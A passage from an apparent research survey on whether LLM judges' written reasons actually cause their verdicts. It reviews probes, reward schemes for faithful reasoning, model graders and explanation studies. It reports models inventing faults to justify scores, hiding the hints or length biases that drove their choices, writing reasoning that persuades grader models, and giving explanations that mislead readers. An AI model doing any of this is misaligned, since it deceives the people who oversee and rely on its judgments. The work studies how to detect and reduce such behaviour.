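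They also tested whether the early answer could change. When they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the models changed at most 20% of their answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, so they seldom needed the reasoning. But when the researchers inserted reasoning containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers on one task, spotting anachronisms. The probes had been almost perfect on that task, with AUCs of 0.988 or higher. So even when a probe can predict an answer in advance and the model can reach it without reasoning, the written reasoning can still change it.

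Boppana and colleagues describe a reversal that happened without intervention. When asked what a line of Python 3 code would print, DeepSeek-R1 first favoured the Python 2 result, and the probe's confidence in that option rose to 90%. At step 38, the model considered the difference between the two versions, and both its written answer and the probe's prediction changed. Most early answers last, however. When the researchers stopped the reasoning as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, the model kept 97% of its performance on MMLU and generated 68% less text.

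To test for a causal effect, Cox and colleagues added the probe's "yes" or "no" direction to the activations while the models wrote. This flipped answers more often than adding an equally large vector in an unrelated direction. Some models then invented support for the new answer, as when one wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others gave true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them, which suggests that the answer doesn't always depend on the written reasoning. But the vector was also added at the tokens that state the answer, so it may have changed them directly. Adding it had little effect on the one reasoning model they tried.

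### What would show that the reasons changed the verdict

A first step is to find the sentence at which the verdict stops changing. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), a study of legal verdicts, decodes the model's current decision from its activations at the end of every sentence. If ℓ_j is the decision after sentence j and n is the last sentence, the commitment step is

t* = the smallest i such that ℓ_j = ℓ_n for every j from i to n.

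This definition doesn't count early decisions that the model later reverses. If t* is late, the stated reasons may have affected the verdict, but the model might instead have kept comparing the answers internally while writing text that had no effect on it.

To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to change the reasons and keep everything else fixed. Let x be the question and its two answers, r a rationale that the judge wrote itself before choosing B, and r₀ neutral text of the same length. The effect of the rationale is

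P(B | x, r) − P(B | x, r₀).

If this is well above zero across many items, the written reasons moved the verdict. The rationale has to be the judge's own. Cox and colleagues' models followed misleading reasoning on questions they didn't need reasoning to answer, and Hao and colleagues showed that inserted thoughts can change an answer, but neither result shows whether the model's own reasons affected its answer.

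Removing one sentence at a time would test the content of the rationale too. If the main stated reason for choosing B is A's mistake, deleting the sentence about the mistake should affect the verdict more than deleting one about tone. The test would still not reveal a cue that shaped the rationale without appearing in it.

The closest published test on judges is *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (2026). Two proprietary judges wrote down evidence about the answers, and a second call had to reach the verdict from that record alone. Over three datasets with 500 comparisons each, agreement with human preferences fell and verdicts depended more on answer order. Neither effect appeared when the judges gave evidence and verdict in one call. The most likely explanation is that judges normally draw on much in the answers that they don't write down. However, the procedure also added a call and froze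 the record, and the study doesn't show which change caused the effects.

Xu's judges sometimes gave verdicts that did not follow from the evidence they had listed. In one condition, they listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict, with instructions to return "conflicting" if the evidence was mixed. GPT-5.6 Terra took a side on 27 claims that the benchmark labels as conflicting, though it had listed evidence for the other side on 18 of them. Claude Sonnet 5 took a side on 33 such claims and had listed opposing evidence on 23. However, a judge might have considered the opposing evidence too weak to count, and no independent reviewers have confirmed the labels.

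None of these studies tracks a judge during outcome-only training. If such training weakens the link between a judge's reasons and its verdict, the judge's own rationale should affect the verdict less at each successive checkpoint, and the commitment step should move towards the first sentence, even if accuracy holds steady or improves.

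## Trials of training that rewards the reasons

A judge's reasons can drift from its verdicts when training rewards only the verdicts, so several teams have added a reward for the reasons. Wang and colleagues at the Qwen team compared each rationale with human reasons, and the R-Align study used a similar comparison. Other teams have tried rewards that need no reference rationale for each item. These rewards check the judge's claims, measure how probable its wording is, or test whether the answer depends on the reasoning. Only some of these trials trained judges. The rest trained models that answer questions or decide whether to act, so their results apply to judges only by analogy.

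### Checking whether the stated faults exist

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a judge of mathematical proofs. It lists any faults it finds and then gives a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal error. Mathematicians had scored a sample of proofs on the same scale. At first, the reward depended only on the output format and on how close the judge's score s′ came to the expert's score s:

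R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

Suppose a proof skips a justification in step 4 and the expert gave it 0.5. A judge earns the full reward if it also gives 0.5, even if it faults step 2, which is fine, for misusing an inequality. Shao and colleagues saw that their judge could invent faults this way whenever a proof was flawed.

Their remedy was a second model that checks the judge's analysis. Mathematicians scored a set of the judge's analyses, and the team trained the second model to predict those scores. It looks at whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the judge's score. Its rating, between 0 and 1, then became part of the judge's reward:

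R = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

Because the terms multiply, an invented fault can now cost the judge its whole reward even if its score is exactly right.

On held-out proofs, the average quality of the judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The second model supplied both the reward and these quality ratings, so some of the rise may come from the judge learning what that model accepts. However, some outside evidence supports the ratings. Shao and colleagues later used the second model to confirm reported faults when labelling new proofs, and in the last two rounds this process replaced human labelling entirely. In spot checks, the labels agreed well with expert opinion.

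The unchanged accuracy resembles the R-Align result, where reasons improved much more than verdicts. Perhaps the judge could already detect flawed proofs but often wrote down the first plausible fault, so correcting the stated fault would not change the score. But the analyses were already fairly good, so there may have been too few invented faults for removing them to affect accuracy.

This reward makes reasons sounder and more consistent with the score, but it doesn't make the judge base its score on them. A judge could mark down a flawed proof for its clumsy style and then look for a real fault to report. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the general difficulty, which is that a reward model receives only the text, not the computation that produced the answer.

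Shao and colleagues also trained a model to write proofs and grade its own work. Before this training, such a model tended to rate its proof correct even when the separate judge easily found flaws. The new reward weighted the quality of the proof at 0.76 and the self-assessment at 0.24. If the proof is worthless, a self-assessment that acknowledges this and lists real faults earns up to 0.24, while one that calls the proof perfect earns nothing. The reward can favor accurate self-assessments because another model can find the faults in the proof. A second model couldn't check a judge's admission that length swayed its verdict, because nothing in the text shows whether it did.

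*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a later proof judge trained with a similar reward, based on agreement with experts' findings. The full system outperformed GPT-5.5, but it also runs eight separate checks on each proof and accepts the proof only if it passes all eight, so the result can't be attributed to the reward alone.

#### Giving credit step by step

A single reward for a whole rationale gives an invented claim the same credit as the sound claims around it. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) addressed this for questions that require facts from several documents. A separate model checks whether each reasoning step uses the required evidence. When a response does better than others to the same question, its supported steps get full credit and its unsupported steps get partial credit. When it does worse, its unsupported steps get the full penalty and its supported steps get a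 reduced one.

This method reduced wrong answers by an average of 4.7 percentage points and raised correct ones by 1.6 compared with earlier reinforcement learning methods. Part of the gain may come from a separate change to the reward, which made declining a question better than guessing. Gui and colleagues call supported steps faithful, but the check shows only that the steps are sound.

### Choosing among rationales that reach the correct verdict

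Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonGRM*, kept the usual outcome filter but changed what happens after it. Where *Self-Taught Evaluators* picks one of the surviving rationales at random, ReasonGRM picks the one with the highest value of

R* = (mean probability of the rationale's tokens) × (mean probability of the verdict's tokens).

If two rationales have average token probabilities of 0.80 and 0.70, and each leads to a verdict with probability 0.99, their scores are 0.79 and 0.69. The first goes into the training set without anyone checking whether its claims are true. The idea behind the score is that a rationale full of doubts and changes of direction contains more improbable tokens than a direct one.

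To test R*, the researchers took rationales from a 32-billion-parameter model trained with verdict rewards. They fine-tuned three other models on correct rationales chosen either at random or for the highest R*. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench.

| Model | Untrained | Random correct rationales | Highest R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 71.3% | 81.9% | 82.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 79.8% | 84.1% | 84.9% |
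| Qwen2.5, 14B | 82.3% | 88.8% | 89.6% |

Training on random correct rationales added between 4 and 11 points, and R* added less than one point more. These scores also don't measure the quality of the reasons.

The evidence on reasons comes from a single case, in which a user asks how long it takes to become a certified public accountant. One answer gives two to three years for the education, then mentions a requirement that takes about five. The original model noticed the contradiction but still chose that answer for its detail, whereas the finished ReasonGRM judge treated the contradiction as decisive. The finished judge was trained on the selected rationales and then with reinforcement learning on hard examples, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of R*.

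R* could even make concealment more common. Ordinary filtering doesn't change how often a judge that decides by length admits it. R* favors the wording that the model is most likely to produce, so it would tend to select a phrase like "more thorough" almost every time. The second factor does little to prevent this, since a verdict is usually near certain by the end of the reasoning, whatever determined it. To measure whether the reasoning made a difference, a reward has to compare the verdict with what the judge would have decided without the reasoning.

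### Rewarding dependence on the reasoning

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* makes such a comparison by cutting off the model's reasoning after each token and measuring how far the probability of the final answer is from its value after the full reasoning. The resulting score is high if the answer becomes likely only near the end. A second score measures whether another model gives the same answer when it sees only the reasoning as when it also sees the question.

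The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. The first score fell on 19 of them and the second on 17. On the puzzles where both scores ended low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well, so the reward had done little to make the model use its written reasoning. When the researchers added both scores to the reward, both rose, and accuracy matched that of training that rewarded only correct answers.

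#### When the model needs a passage but not its content

Cutting off a model's reasoning removes its content, but it also puts the model in an unfamiliar situation. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found that this second effect can be very large. Their model, Qwen3-8B, follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. The reward was

r = 1 + 0.3 · dep for a correct decision, and 0 for a wrong one,

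where dep is 1 if the decision after the full reasoning differs from the decision after a cut-off version, and 0 otherwise.

Keeping only the first half of the untrained model's reasoning changed 27.7% of its decisions, which looks like substantial dependence. But replacing the reasoning with neutral text of the same length changed 40.3%. Without real reasoning, the model fell back on a default of speaking almost every time. Mendi and Bent therefore measured the effect of content as the difference between the two figures, 12.6 percentage points. They trained three copies of the model with each reward and measured that difference again:

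| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | 4.6 | −7.0 | 11.0 |
| Correct decisions plus the dependence bonus | 8.0 | 11.0 | 6.3 |

None of the six runs exceeded the untrained model's 12.6. Results varied less with the bonus, but runs with the plain reward differed from each other by up to 18 points, so three runs with each reward are too few to establish a benefit. If Mendi and Bent had done only one run with each reward, they could have reported a gain or a loss depending on the run.

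They suggest that the model could earn the bonus by coming to depend on having a reasoning passage, whatever the passage said. A judge could do the same. Suppose it picks the first answer when something interrupts its reasoning, and the longer answer otherwise. In the boiling-water example, it would pick A when cut off and B when allowed to finish. B is correct and the decision changed, so the judge would earn 1.3 instead of 1, even if its rationale praised B's tone. Judges do have defaults like this. When Villuri and colleagues read judges' verdicts too early, the judges nearly always favoured the first answer.

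The null result may have a simpler explanation, which is that the model had little to learn from. As in RM-R1's training, it learns only from differences in reward within a group of attempts, and in the original set-up about 15 of every 16 groups had none. Mendi and Bent got far more usable groups from a later run with more varied attempts, but the quality of the decisions didn't improve.

Interruption could also explain part of the gains in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, since the paper's first score has no comparison with neutral text. The rise in the second score is harder to explain this way, because that score depends on what another model can learn from the text.

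#### Shuffling the steps

*CRoS* avoids removing anything. It keeps every line of the reasoning but shuffles their order, and rewards correct responses according to how much the shuffling lowers the log-probability of the answer:

F = ℓ(original order) − average ℓ(shuffled orders).

A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model trained this way disclosed 34.0% of the hints that had changed its answers, compared with 20.2% for the best of the other rewards. Its accuracy on unfamiliar puzzles was 46.8%, compared with 41.8% after training with an ordinary outcome reward. Training with the reward based on cutting off the reasoning lowered accuracy on those puzzles from the untrained model's 37.0% to 34.2%. The researchers found that such rewards can lead models to write less informative reasoning and to explore and correct themselves less.

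Shuffling works well for puzzles because each step builds on the last. A judge's rationale is often a list of merits and faults that reads equally well in any order, so a judge could rely on every item and still score close to zero. It could also raise its score by writing sentences that make no sense out of order. A frozen copy of the starting model calculates F, so the score shows how much the starting model would rely on the order, and the trained model may no longer rely on it.

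#### Whether dependence is always desirable

Making a verdict depend on bad reasons may make it worse. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared judges that write a critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all, and used their verdicts to train other models. Writing the critique after the verdict gave the best average results in 12 of 16 settings. The study suggests that an inaccurate critique can mislead a weaker judge, and that putting the verdict first prevents this. Any method that makes verdicts depend more on written reasons, including locking a judge's notes before it gives scores, carries the same risk unless the reasons are sound.

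### Reasoning that other models can follow

Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* that reasoning is more likely to be faithful if other models can follow it to the same answer. Their method, REMUL, cuts a model's reasoning at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length. Three other models, called listeners, continue the reasoning from each cut without seeing the original answer. The first model earns one point for each of the nine continuations that reaches the original answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

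The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on 1,250 logic and common-sense questions and tested it on four harder sets. The table gives averages over those sets. The early-answer score is higher when the model needs more of its reasoning to answer correctly.

| Reward | Accuracy | Hints disclosed | Early-answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.43 |
| Correct answers only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.39 |
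| Listeners' agreement only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.48 |
| Both in one reward | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.43 |
| Disclosing hints only | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.39 |
| REMUL: listeners' agreement, then separate training on answers | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.46 |

Rewarding only correct answers slightly reduced both disclosure and reliance on the reasoning. Rewarding agreement raised both but made the model less accurate. Rewarding correctness and agreement together left the model worse than before on accuracy and disclosure. During that combined training, agreement rose slowly while correctness stopped improving.

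One cause of the conflict may be the published formula, which gives up to nine points for agreement and only three for a correct answer. A wrong answer that every listener repeats therefore scores three times as much as a correct answer that no listener reaches. Wang and colleagues' reward instead multiplies its two parts, so a wrong verdict scores zero.

Sivakumaran and colleagues resolved the conflict by separating the two kinds of training. After rewarding agreement, they fine-tuned the model on correct answers alone, leaving the reasoning out of the loss. This recovered accuracy and kept most of the gain in disclosure. But it trains the model to give the right answer from both the question and the reasoning, so the model can learn to ignore the reasoning. That may be why the early-answer score fell from 0.48 to 0.46.

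The easiest way for a judge to win agreement would be to open with its answer, such as "B is clearly better", and all three listeners would probably follow. The trained models don't seem to have done this, since their early-answer scores would then have fallen. But listeners also see the question, so if they share a judge's preference for long answers, a rationale that calls the longer answer "more thorough" will lead them to the same verdict without revealing why the judge chose it. *CRoS* therefore classes REMUL as a test of whether reasoning is sufficient for the answer, not whether it caused the answer. Using different models as listeners may reduce shared biases. When the listeners were three copies of the original model, accuracy held up but the gains in disclosure mostly disappeared.

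As the row for disclosing hints shows, rewarding admissions directly produced by far the most disclosure, but the model's answers depended less on its reasoning and became less accurate. Sivakumaran and colleagues conclude that this reward treats one symptom of unfaithful reasoning. A judge trained this way might learn to mention expert labels, for example, without becoming any more open about the influence of length.

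### Filtering by the model's internal activity

Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, used a probe to discourage reasoning that continues after the model could already give the right answer. They stopped the model at each step of a response and made it answer. They called the first step at which it answered correctly the commitment point and labelled everything after it performative. They trained the probe to recognise performative steps from a model's activations.

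In the method Parekh and Goyal call ProFIL, a frozen copy of the original model processes each response during reinforcement learning, and the probe scores the copy's activations. If the average score is too high, the response gets no reward, even if its answer is correct. Because the copy never changes, the model in training can change the score only by changing what it writes, not by rearranging its own activations.

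The table shows how much reasoning the probe flagged after training with and without the filter. For tool use, the figures are the share of a response's planning blocks that the probe flagged, averaged across responses. For the other tasks, they are the share of responses it flagged.

| Task | Ordinary training | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Programming | 26.7% | 7.6% |
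| Tool use | 52.7% | 46.8% |
| Exam questions | 1.6% | 0.8% |

Parekh and Goyal report these as cuts of 11% to 100%. The 100% cut was from three flagged responses in 500 to none, and the 50% cut, on exam questions, was from eight to four. Only the programming result is strong. GPT-4.1, which saw neither the probe's scores nor its labels, rated 73% of filtered programming responses as faithful, compared with 49% of ordinary ones. A length penalty shortened the programming responses but raised the share flagged to 37.4%, so brevity alone doesn't explain the filter's effect. However, the final model solved fewer programming problems, at 18.3% compared with 21.4%. Each condition also had only one training run, and Why2Speak shows how misleading a single run can be.

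Parekh and Goyal acknowledge that removing text after the commitment point doesn't make the remaining text causal. A model could also earn the reward by delaying the decisive step until the end. Judges pose a further problem because the commitment point is the first step at which the model would answer correctly if forced to answer. With two answers to choose from, a judge that always defaults to the first will be right half the time before it has compared anything, and in those cases the method would label its whole comparison as performative. The stricter definition in *Cited but Not Consulted*, which ignores decisions that the model later reverses, would help but still wouldn't distinguish a lucky default from a real decision.

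Reasons written after a decision can also be faithful, and a filter against late reasoning would push the judge to leave them out.

### What the methods cost

The methods differ in what they need beyond labels for the correct verdict or answer.

| What the method rewards or selects | Extra material | Extra work for each response in training |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that a second model confirms | Expert scores for the judge's analyses | One analysis by the second model |
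| The most probable correct rationale | None | Almost none, since the model computes the probabilities as it writes |
| Decisions that change when the reasoning is cut off | None | One extra decision |
| Reasoning that listeners can follow | Three listener models | Nine continuations |
| Reasoning before the commitment point | A probe and the weights of a frozen model | One pass through the frozen model |

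All of this extra work happens during training, and the finished judge is no slower to use. On programming tasks, Parekh and Goyal's filter took about 0.3 seconds per response, compared with 0.5 seconds for the training update. Training each probe took about two hours on one graphics processor. The method requires the model's activations, so an outside developer can't apply it to a closed model.

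Human-written reasons are often the most expensive training material, but annotators sometimes write a sentence or two alongside each label anyway. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) use these reasons to train a judge. One copy of the judge writes a rationale after reading only the two answers. Another copy also reads the annotator's reason, and training moves the first copy's token probabilities towards the second's. Passages where the judge names and defines its criteria make up 16.7% of the text but account for 44.4% of the difference between the copies. The resulting judges beat those trained with outcome-only reinforcement learning by 2 to 9 percentage points on subjective comparisons and stayed competitive on objective ones.

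However, the annotator's reason usually reveals the preferred answer. The second copy is therefore much like a model that writes a rationale after being told the label, and the first may learn to name a respectable criterion for a choice it made for other reasons. Hong and colleagues report better verdicts, which does not rule this out.

Developers could better test whether the verdict depends on the reasons by giving the bonus only when the judge's own reasons affect the verdict more than neutral text of the same length does. This would take comparatively little computation, since it adds only one more decision per response. Mendi and Bent recommend rewards with this kind of control, but leave training a model with one to future work.

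## What people and models can learn from a judge's explanation

A reader may use a judge's explanation to check a claim in it, find out why the judge reached its verdict, or predict what the judge will do next. Only the last two uses require the explanation to be faithful.

Suppose the judge in the boiling-water example writes that answer A wrongly blames cold air. A teacher marking A can look up the physics and confirm the mistake, even if the judge based its verdict on length instead. But a developer who wants to know whether the judge goes by accuracy, or anyone deciding whether to use it on new material, needs to know what drove the verdict. If they believe the explanation, they will expect the judge to choose a short correct answer over a long wrong one, but a judge that goes by length will choose the long one.

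An unfaithful explanation can still help a reader predict a judge's verdicts if the reader doesn't take it literally. If a judge writes "more thorough" whenever it prefers the longer answer, a reader who notices the pattern can predict its verdicts from length. But noticing the pattern requires comparing many explanations with the answers, which few readers do.

### Checking a claim

People find more faults when a model suggests some. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to criticise summaries and showed the critiques to people who were looking for flaws. When a summary's writer had planted a flaw and made it hard to spot, people found it 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they could see up to eight of the model's critiques. They were not just accepting whatever the model wrote, since the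 writers of these misleading summaries judged 71% of the flaws people reported valid when people had help and 73% when they did not.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) did similar work on code. The trained models' critiques beat human ones in 63% of comparisons on code with naturally occurring errors, but the models also invented bugs. Teams of a person and a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones, presumably because the person could check each claim against the code.

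However, confirming a claim does not confirm the verdict. A's mistake may be real, but B may contain a worse one that the judge leaves out. Such an omission is easy to miss in a one-sided rationale, and one-sided rationales became much more common when the Qwen team rewarded only verdicts.

### When the reader is another model

People cannot read every rationale in a large training run, so developers often have a second model read them. Several of the rewards given for good reasons depend on such a model, which fluent text can mislead.

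In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had ten models grade short factual answers as right or wrong. The graders saw either the answer alone or the answer with the reasoning of the model that gave it. That reasoning was not a judge's, but a model that checks a judge's rationale has a similar task.

Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, and only 23% were right. When it also graded them, it passed 57.8% without the reasoning and 88.0% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed fewer with the reasoning (18.8%) than without it (43.0%). The table shows the two kinds of error separately.

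| Grader | Wrong answers passed, without reasoning | Wrong answers passed, with reasoning | Right answers failed, without reasoning | Right answers failed, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The reasoning helped Claude catch most of the wrong answers it had been passing, and its agreement with the truth rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. But Claude also began to reject almost half of the right answers, perhaps because it found flaws in the reasoning behind them. Right answers can follow from flawed reasoning, as outcome filtering shows. The reasoning could also persuade strong graders. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote it, every grader passed more answers after seeing it.

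Tu and colleagues then inserted four true but irrelevant facts, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, at the start of the reasoning. GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, although the answers were the same. With the facts at the end, it fell only to 39.2%. The graders evidently responded to how smoothly the reasoning read as well as to its content. They had to give a verdict immediately and might have done better if allowed to reason first.

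Training can make the problem worse. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that reasoning trained to justify a rewarded choice can persuade a model that reads it, though it almost never fooled a larger model. A model can also prefer the less honest text. GPT-4o, for example, scored responses that concealed a hint above those that admitted it.

#### Finding the broken step

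In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested whether models can find a known fault in someone else's reasoning. They took 450 mathematical solutions in which people had marked every step correct, and had a model rewrite one step in the middle of each so that it no longer followed. Three models from 2025 then had to identify the broken step or report that there was none. Mittal and Arike call reasoning faithful when its steps follow from each other and none is missing, which is closer to soundness than to faithfulness in the causal sense.

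The graders reported a fault in 88% to 94% of the altered solutions, but identified the faulty step in only 56% to 68%. They also reported a fault in 40% to 55% of the solutions that had none. If half the solutions in a set were faulty, about 62% of those GPT-4.1 flagged would be faulty, compared with about 70% for o4-mini, the best of the three graders. Filtering rationales with these graders would discard many good ones.

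The graders were too lenient about gaps. They still gave solutions about 3 out of 4 for completeness after the researchers deleted 70% of the middle steps. A judge's rationale that jumps from one observation to a verdict might get a similarly generous score. Newer models would probably do better on both tests, but a developer should measure how often a reader raises false alarms and misses gaps before using its ratings as a reward.

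### What a model can detect but not put into words

A judge may recognise the worse answer without being able to say what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues devised a way to measure this. They trained one model to write answers, to rate whether an answer has flaws, and to write critiques. Because the same model did all three, anything it could use to rate an answer should also have been available when it wrote a critique. They compared three scores:

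- G, the average quality of a single answer.
- D, the quality when the model writes two answers and keeps the one it rates as less likely to be flawed.
- C, the quality when the model writes two answers, criticises both, and keeps the one whose critique people consider less serious. A critique that people reject counts as harmless.

The discrimination-critique gap is D − C. Suppose half of the model's answers are good. Choosing by the model's ratings gives a good answer 70% of the time (D), and choosing by its critiques gives one 62% of the time (C). The gap is 8 percentage points. It represents quality that the model can detect but not explain to a person.

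The gap was positive for summaries and for a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, and negative for addition and for questions about a passage. It can be negative because people check the critiques, so an unsure model can offer a guess and let them reject it. For summaries, the gap stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest, because larger models wrote better critiques but also got better at telling good summaries from bad.

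A positive gap need not mean that the model sees a fault it cannot describe. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model might recognise a summary's writer by their style and know that this person's summaries tend to be flawed. Such a judge would often give the right verdict, but no valid criticism of the text would reveal why. If it had to give a reason, it would have to find a fault that had played no part in its decision.

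#### What later work shows

Later studies address parts of this question but do not repeat the same measurement. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* trained critics on code. On JudgeBench, which also covers general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, they distinguished better answers from worse about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So models that learn to write useful critiques can also judge answers well, at least in the case of these critics. But the result does not show whether their critiques included everything their verdicts relied on.

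*RealCritic* (2025) tests whether critiques lead to a corrected answer. Given only wrong solutions, Llama 3.1 70B reached the right answer on 85.3% of school word problems and 18.7% of olympiad problems. The test is demanding because a model can correctly identify a fault and still be unable to solve the problem.

The graders in Mittal and Arike's experiment show a more direct gap, between detecting a fault and locating it. o4-mini reported a fault in 94% of broken solutions and found the right step in 68%. But it also reported a fault in 40% of perfect solutions, so some of its correct reports must have been luck. The 26-point difference therefore overstates how often it detected a real fault but could not locate it.

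Training a judge on its reasons may narrow the gap between those reasons and its verdicts. The DeepSeekMath-V2 judge, for instance, got better at naming faults but not at scoring proofs. Rewarding only verdicts may widen the gap. That is one possible reading of the R-Align study, where a 14B judge's reasons got worse while its verdicts did not.

### Predicting the next verdict

If an explanation reveals a model's criteria, readers should be able to use it to predict the model's answer to a slightly different question. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability.

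Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 people GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a related one, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. The participants' accuracy rose slightly, from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose a lot, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The gain in accuracy was 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Some of the extra confidence may come from seeing the question a second time.

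Their notes show that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. In other cases, participants relied on a detail that was irrelevant to the next answer. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of an explanation that is persuasive but not diagnostic. Models given the same prediction task gained far more from the explanations than people did, and their predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. Testing explanations on models is therefore a poor substitute for testing them on people.

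#### Rules that summarise a judge

Another approach is to give people a summary of how a judge behaves in general. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) introduces GloVE, a method for summarizing judges that label requests as harmful or harmless. GloVE collects the concepts that seem to support or oppose each verdict, keeps those that fit the words that most influenced that verdict, and merges them into rules. For instance, a rule might be that the judge labels a request harmful because it mentions making weapons, despite a video-game setting.

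Eighteen people used either GloVE's rules or a simpler word-based summary to predict a judge's verdicts on ten requests. They were right 60% of the time with GloVE and 58% with the simpler summary, not a significant difference. Guessing would give 50%. No group made predictions without the rules or the summary, so the study cannot show whether either one helped. Participants rated GloVE as more useful, which is another sign that people's opinion of an explanation is a weak guide to what they have learned from it.

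The rules were part of the problem. On the study's dataset, they matched one judge's verdicts 74% of the time and another's 60%, so even someone who applied them perfectly would have made many wrong predictions. Gajcin and colleagues also found that people struggled to understand the rules, so adding detail to match the judge better could make the rules harder to use.

#### Better results with model readers

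The strongest evidence that explanations help with prediction comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models for decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease, given a short list of facts. Five other models then predicted each model's decision on a similar case that differed in at most two facts. The gain from an explanation is

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

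The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors. Raising accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, would remove 30% of them. A model's own explanation also helped more than an explanation from another model that had made the same decision, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests the explanations contained some information about the model's criteria that an outsider could not guess.

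However, between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five readers. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, explaining that it would not intervene because the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it made the car swerve into the men. A reader who trusted the explanation would have predicted that it would let the car continue again.

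*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results on behaviour found in ordinary conversations. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 responses when the code's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". Another model then tried to predict whether edits like this would change the first model's behaviour. Three tools that interpret a model's activations did not improve its predictions over those it could make from the conversation alone. The tools' output usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. Training models to predict how such edits would affect their own behaviour improved their predictions substantially, while training them to explain their behaviour gave mixed results.

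The two studies tested different kinds of explanation, but the task probably matters too. A heart-disease case has about ten facts, so an explanation can help just by showing which ones mattered. An ordinary prompt has far more features, and the one that matters may be something unexpected, such as a parameter's name. Comparing two essays is more like the ordinary prompt, unless the judge works from a short, fixed list of criteria.

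### When a true reason gives bad advice

Even a true reason may not show what would change a decision. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) studied explanations that language models wrote for people whose requests a rule system had refused. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the limit and owned a suitable home, and either fact was enough for a refusal. Gemma-4-12B's explanation mentioned only the assets. If the family reduced its assets and applied again, the system would still refuse it because of the home.

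Let R₁, R₂, … be the smallest sets of facts, excluding what the person is asking for, that are each enough for a refusal. Changing the facts in an explanation can reverse the decision only if the explanation includes at least one fact from each set. Here R₁ contains the assets and R₂ contains the home, so an explanation has to mention both.

Arunkumar tested 20 models on seven rule systems, including rules for food assistance and student aid. The rules could be run exactly, so the study could compute whether a change would reverse a refusal. Among explanations that fully stated at least one correct reason, 37% cited nothing that would have reversed the refusal if changed. The strongest models avoided this failure in 92% to 99% of cases with several reasons for refusal, but averaged 84% when there were four or more. Asking for every applicable rule helped all the models that had much room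 to improve.

Whether a second model noticed the failure depended on what it was asked. Three models rated whether the stated reasons were correct. They gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings hardly distinguished useful explanations from useless ones. GPT-6 Luna did much better when asked whether changing exactly the stated facts would reverse the decision, ranking a useful explanation above a useless one 97% of the time, compared with 67% for a weaker model.

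These explanations describe decisions by a separate rule system, so they don't show how well a judge reports its own decisions. But the same logic applies to judges. If A's mistake and B's helpful example are each enough to make a judge choose B, an explanation that mentions only the mistake is true but incomplete. If someone corrects the mistake and submits A again, the judge will still choose B. An auditor who runs the same test could wrongly conclude that the mistake never mattered.

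### A worked audit

A developer can combine these ideas to audit a judge without access to its weights. All the numbers in this example are invented.

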